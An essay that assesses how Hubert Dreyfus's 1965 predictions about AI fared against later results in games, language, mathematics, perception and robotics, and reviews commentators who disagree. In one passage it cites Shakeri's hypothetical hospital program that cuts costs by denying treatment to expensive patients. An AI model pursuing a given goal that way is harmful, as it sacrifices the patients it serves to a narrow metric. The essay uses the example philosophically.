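| Go | Significant progress needs a different sort of computer (1965) | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | Partly: search, but trained networks guided it |
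| Translation and ordinary language | Digital computers can't do it (1965) | Neural networks took over Google's translation service; language models answer everyday questions | From late 2016; 2026 | No: networks learned from text |
| Mathematics | Simon's important new theorem is a long way off (1965) | A program proved the Robbins conjecture; AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 1996; July 2025 | Yes in 1996: search by explicit rules. No in 2025: trained models |
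| Picking out what matters | Programs depend on people to do this for them (1965) | AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to consider; KataGo overlooked the danger to its rings | 2017; 2022 | No: trained networks |
| Perception | Digital computers can't recognise varied and distorted patterns (1965) | A network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest; tiny changes to a picture could still fool such networks | 2012; 2014 | No: trained networks |
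| Bodily skill | The outlook for a ping-pong robot is "not very promising" (1967) | A robot beat beginners at table tennis; robot arms folded origami | 2024; 2025 | Mostly no: trained networks |

Chess is the clearest case where a method Dreyfus criticised did better than he forecast. By 1979 he accepted that a program could in principle become world champion. But he argued that programs score features such as the number of pieces, while masters see aspects such as overextension, which depend on the player's long-range plan. Advanced pieces may be overextended in one game and part of a sound attack on the king in another. He therefore expected that wherever expertise comes from experience, some experts would still outperform the best programs.

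Deep Blue used more than 8,000 handwritten factors. For example, a pawn in front of a rook usually lowered the rook's value, but less so if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing something. Nielsen reports that this rule was crucial in the second game against Kasparov. With enough rules and search, Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without seeing the game as a master does. Dreyfus was right that people and programs played differently, but wrong that this would keep the best people ahead.

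His claims about language fared worse. In 1979 he proposed a good test of whether a program understood a story about a restaurant: it should know whether the waitress wore clothes, whether she walked forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. He also said that a computer would count as intelligent only if it could summarise a short story. Today's language models, which are neural networks trained largely to predict the next word of a text, routinely answer such questions and summarise stories.

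In August 2016 Taylor wrote that one neural-network approach to translation was still worse than conventional methods but improving faster. Within months, Google began moving its translation service to neural networks. Such networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Taylor notes that subtracting "uncle" from "aunt" gives almost the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". Later models also adjust each word's numbers to fit the words around it, so "pen" gets different numbers near "toy box" than near "bottle of ink". Papert said a program could deal with Dreyfus's circle of words and contexts by treating it as something to calculate, and these models do much the same.

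Dreyfus chose such simple questions because he thought a program that couldn't answer them must have got its other answers by "tricks or lucky guesses". By that test, today's models aren't just guessing. They have no human bodies, which counts against his embodiment claim, although they learned from text written by people who have bodies.

In mathematics, Dreyfus was right to be sceptical in 1965. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof missed by the greatest mathematicians of the previous 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem was elementary (the angles opposite the equal sides of an isosceles triangle are equal) and that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. Simon's deadline of 1967 passed without a computer proving an important new theorem. In 1996 a program that searched by explicit rules did prove the Robbins conjecture, an open problem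 in algebra since the 1930s, so symbolic methods had some success in mathematics.

Trained models have since become good at proofs too. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems already had solutions, so the Robbins conjecture is a better test of Simon's prediction. If the conjecture counts as important, his prediction came true almost thirty years late. Dreyfus thought that proofs in the harder parts of mathematics need intuition as well as calculation. That may well be true, but digital computers have still been able to produce them.

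His criticism still has the most force when it concerns picking out what matters. In 1992 he described a baseball manager whose computer holds every player's statistics. A substitute batter has a lower average overall, a higher one in day games and a lower one against left-handed pitchers, and the manager can't learn from more statistics which of these to go by. Trained networks now learn what to attend to. Nobody gave AlphaGo Zero a list of the features that make a move worth considering. But KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a network can learn what matters in ordinary games and still miss it in a strange one, where a human amateur would see it.

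Neural networks' record on perception is also uneven. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the yearly contest to recognise photographs from the giant ImageNet database, which Hsu treats as the turning point for deep learning. Taylor describes a Google network that learned to recognise cats' faces from unlabelled YouTube stills. But Nielsen points to 2014 research in which changes too small for people to notice made a very good network misclassify pictures. Like the network in the tank story, it was probably relying on something other than what people see.

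Robots have made the ping-pong forecast look poor, but only after a long time. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. In 2025 the company showed its Gemini Robotics model using robot arms to fold origami and pack a snack into a plastic bag. These demonstrations support a weaker conclusion than the results in language do. They show that trained networks can control a body skilfully, but not that a robot can learn what matters by living in a body, which Dreyfus thought human intelligence depended on.

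## Why do later commentators disagree about whether he was right?

Commentators who agree about what AlphaGo and today's language models do can still disagree about Dreyfus. They disagree partly about whether in 1965 he was ruling out all digital computers or only programs that follow written rules. They also disagree about whether success at a task answers an argument about understanding, and whether people's inability to state the rules behind a skill shows that no machine can have it.

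### Digital computers or written rules?

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the 1965 report in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). For each prediction, they identified the type of claim, its basis and how much the forecaster knew about the subject, then compared the prediction with later events. They classed Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no apparent familiarity with AI, who relied on philosophical argument and on the field's record of early success followed by disappointment.

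They judged Dreyfus partly vindicated. He had expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and had identified ambiguity in language as a serious obstacle, so they thought he was often right for the right reasons. In their view, his main mistake was to push his predictions to extremes, especially in suggesting that computers were near their limit and that the long-run hope lay in non-digital machines. By the time they wrote, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show Jeopardy!. Dreyfus had since said that he never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, but they gave this no weight because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit.

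One critic objected that a forecaster who answers "never" to everything will look good whenever progress is slow. Similarly, if three-quarters of the people in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is 75% accurate without having learned anything. The warning is reasonable but doesn't quite fit Dreyfus, who said in 1965 that two of his four classes of activity could be programmed.

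The same disagreement came up in an online argument about AI forecasts. An essayist had written that Dreyfus thought the techniques popular in 1965 were insufficient for human-level AI. A commenter replied that the summary of Dreyfus's report goes much further and says that only two kinds of intelligent activity can be programmed. The other side answered that these passages were complaints about the algorithms of the day. The commenter then quoted a sentence saying that the attempt to program digital computers with "fully formed adult intelligence must fail". The other side conceded that this sentence seemed to rule out the hardware, but wanted to see the context.

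The sentence is weaker evidence than it looks because it refers only to a "fully formed adult." Near the end of the same 1972 book, Dreyfus left open whether a computer could start out like a child and become intelligent by learning. He said only that the question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time.

But the 1965 wording favours the hardware reading. Dreyfus reasoned in his introduction that any intelligent artefact would have to run on a digital computer, because no other fast, all-purpose information processor existed. He promised to show which kinds of behaviour "lie beyond the capacities of digital computer programs", and he didn't limit this to one style of program. Papert understood him to mean that some activities could not be programmed on "any conceivable digital computer".

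The other reading rests on his arguments. He argued that a program needs rules for applying its rules, then rules for applying those, and so on without end. This is a problem only for programs that work by applying explicit rules. In their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig concluded that his real target was one way of programming computers. They joked that a book called *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do* might have had less impact. White's *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* likewise presents him as doubting "conventional methods".

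Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, highlights a remark by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that Dreyfus used to support his case. Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, organised so that single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network fairly well, since nobody can easily say what one connection does. But Shannon was describing how the machine is organised, and a digital computer can simulate that organisation.

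Dreyfus seems to have claimed more in 1965 than his arguments supported. Some commentators judge him by what he said about digital computers and find it false, while others look at the arguments he gave, which were about written rules, and find them largely correct.

### Performance and understanding

A program can succeed at a task for the wrong reason. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, describes a University of Washington program that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Fjelland presents this as an accident, but the researchers chose the pictures deliberately to see whether people would notice the problem. Unlike Dreyfus's story about the tanks, this one happened, and it is a good reason not to infer understanding from a single test score.

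Fjelland concludes that Dreyfus's arguments against general AI are still valid. He concedes that AlphaGo can handle tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, and that this makes one of Dreyfus's main arguments look obsolete. But he argues that AlphaGo has tacit knowledge only of an idealised world much simpler than the one people live in.

Fjelland's main argument is that computers can't handle causal questions because they can't intervene in the world. A correlation holds equally in both directions, so it can't show by itself which of two things produces the other. To find out, someone has to change one of them and see what happens. In London around 1850, customers of one water company suffered 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households, while customers of another suffered 37. The physician John Snow suspected the water and had a pump sealed, and by Fjelland's account the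 epidemic then ended. Fjelland therefore expects computers to fail what Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the "mini-Turing test", in which a machine must answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old.

Language models have no bodies but now answer unfamiliar causal questions well, which counts against him. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Fjelland could reply that such models only draw on what people discovered by intervening. But most people also rely on others' discoveries to know that smoking causes lung cancer, and Fjelland himself explains that the researchers couldn't wait decades for an experiment, so they relied on correlations among existing smokers. Some programs also do intervene. AlphaGo Zero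 learned by making moves and seeing what followed, although only on a Go board.

Fjelland's other evidence is also weaker now. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for human-like conversation five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly and added that the question was dumb, but couldn't explain why, which he thought any child could do. Today's language models can easily explain it. He also treated DeepMind's losses, which reached $572 million in 2018, as a sign that its methods had found few uses. Later in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes.

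Fjelland also makes a broader claim, that computers will never have human-like intelligence unless they grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. A program with the full range of human abilities but no upbringing would refute this if "human-like" refers to what a system can do, but not if it refers to a way of living. Mark Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021) argues that computation can't produce understanding of any kind, causal or otherwise. That claim is even harder to refute with evidence, because a perfect score on the mini-Turing test wouldn't count against it.

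Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, concedes much more to neural networks. Most language models use a method called attention to decide which parts of a text matter to each word. The network turns each word into a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It compares one word's query with another word's key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, then divides by a constant to get a score, s. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

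weight = eˢ / (sum of eˢ over all the words)

Suppose a network is processing "pen" in a sentence about a toy box, and it weighs only two other words. If "box" scores 2 and "was" scores 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so "box" has far more influence on how the network represents "pen". These numbers come from training, not from a rule someone wrote saying that boxes matter to pens. Shakeri accepts that this lets a network "zero in" on what is relevant without the regress Dreyfus described.

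But Shakeri argues that deep learning falls into a different trap, "optimization as ontology". Such a system treats everything as a quantity to compare on a single scale, and it can't assess whether calculating is the right response. In one of Shakeri's examples, a hospital program told to reduce costs does so by denying treatment to expensive patients. A person might question whether to minimise costs at all. Shakeri attributes the difference to what Heidegger called care, the concern of a being to whom things matter because it will die.

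A system that objected to a goal it was given would seem to be evidence against this claim, and language models often object to harmful instructions. Shakeri could answer that they object because developers trained them to. But then no behaviour could count against the claim, since any behaviour of a trained model comes from its training. Shakeri writes that a model that can't rot can't care, which comes close to accepting this.

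One of Shakeri's examples, that some image generators have drawn trousers with three legs, is easier to test. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli showed in 2024 that certain generators assemble pictures from small patches that fit their neighbours, with nothing to make the whole picture fit together. Shakeri adds that such a program does not understand that trousers are made for a two-legged body, and doubts that more data or larger networks could fix this in principle. Newer generators rarely make the mistake, although they don't have bodies either.

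In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2026) argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique. In the 1980s she studied people struggling with a photocopier's help system, which often misjudged what they were doing because it could detect little more than which buttons they pressed. People make sense of each other together, in situations nobody can fully anticipate, and she holds that this ability can't be reduced to digital input. Her aim is partly political, because she wants to draw attention to the people and businesses responsible for what these systems do.

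If her claim is about what happens in conversation, researchers could test it by having a system with cameras and microphones work alongside someone for weeks, and checking whether it notices and clears up misunderstandings as well as a colleague would. If it did and she still said that it wasn't really taking part, her claim would be about what taking part means, which the system's performance can't settle.

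This defence of Dreyfus also changes the question he started with. In 1965 he set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious, and asked how far a digital computer could be programmed to show simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games and reading sentences. Papert noted in 1968 that discussions easily slid from whether a mechanical chess champion was feasible to whether it would have an inner life like ours, and said Dreyfus was mainly addressing feasibility. A machine's success at a task is therefore fair evidence against much of what Dreyfus claimed in 1965, even if it leaves his account of human understanding intact.

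### Skills nobody can put into rules

Russell and Norvig's main reply to Dreyfus, much like Papert's, is that failing to imagine the rules behind a skill doesn't show that there aren't any. They rely on Alan Turing, who discussed the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing separated rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds. People clearly lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but it doesn't follow that no laws govern their behaviour. Turing said he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

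Alan Turing gave the example of a small program he had written, which returned a sixteen-digit number for any sixteen-digit number entered. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. The program followed exact rules, but an observer would probably never find them.

Dreyfus had a good answer to part of this objection. If no amount of failure can show that the rules don't exist, then failure can't count against the researchers looking for them. He complained that they treated the existence of such rules as an axiom, when it was a hypothesis that their results should test. This was sound advice about where to put research money, and decades of trying to write common sense down as rules did go badly. But although it's a good reason to bet against that method, it doesn't prove that machines can't have the skill.

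A neural network learns a skill without anyone writing it down, so a machine can learn to recognise faces from examples even though people can't state how they do it. Russell and Norvig noted in 2003 that AI researchers had taken up many of the issues Dreyfus raised, including background knowledge, uncertainty and learning. They saw this as evidence that AI was making progress, not that it was impossible.

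The old inference that machines can't do what people can't explain still appears in recent work. In their 2024 paper *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid checked Dreyfus's list of limits against AI that combines learning with written rules. They argued that developers can't build a creative machine because they can't put into words how creativity works. But AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions even though nobody could put into words how to do that.

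They were more generous about common sense, allowing that Siri and similar assistants had some. Their evidence was weak, since looking up local traffic or listing flights takes little common sense. Language models are now much better evidence, because they can answer everyday questions that nobody prepared them for.

Schuering and Schmid said that a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid a person only appears to reason ethically, because its programmers made the decision in advance. They made a similar point about medical programs that apply experts' if-then rules about consent. This explanation doesn't fit newer language models, which can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma without a rule for it. Danica Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly higher than that of a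 New York Times ethics columnist. Schuering and Schmid's doubts about reliability still have some force, because the ratings show that the advice is persuasive and understandable but not that a model will act on it reliably.

They also concluded that AI couldn't replicate creativity, intuition, empathy or emotion. The judgement on creativity was out of date within about a year, at least in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. Whether AI can replicate intuition depends on the definition, but AlphaGo's choice of promising moves already resembled what Dreyfus meant by it. Neither result is evidence about whether a machine can feel anything.

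### The first-step fallacy

One of Dreyfus's last papers, in 2012, was about the first-step fallacy, a term he adapted from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to human-level AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed it in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and listed systems that people had hailed as first steps, including Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense.

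Watson is a good example of the fallacy. In 2011 it won more than three times as much money on Jeopardy! as either of the show's two best players. IBM then set out to turn it into a super-doctor. According to Fjelland, some of the projects closed, others failed spectacularly, and only assistants for routine tasks survived.

After GPT-3, OpenAI and its competitors built larger models of the same general kind and trained them further, and a single model can now write software, solve olympiad problems, interpret photographs and discuss a short story. Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was therefore much closer to the truth than saying the same of Deep Blue, whose methods led to little outside chess. Mitchell was right that one impressive result doesn't show that more progress will follow. But the fallacy doesn't help anyone tell in advance which first steps will lead further.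 For GPT-3, the better evidence was that the same method kept improving at many tasks as the models grew.

Chauvet made a stronger claim in 2018, that AI repeats a cycle of early success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty every thirty years, around 1958, 1988 and 2018. The pattern is less regular than Chauvet suggests, because Dreyfus's report, which Chauvet places in 1958, dates from 1965. The third stall also did not happen, and AI made some of the fastest progress in its history in the years after 2018.
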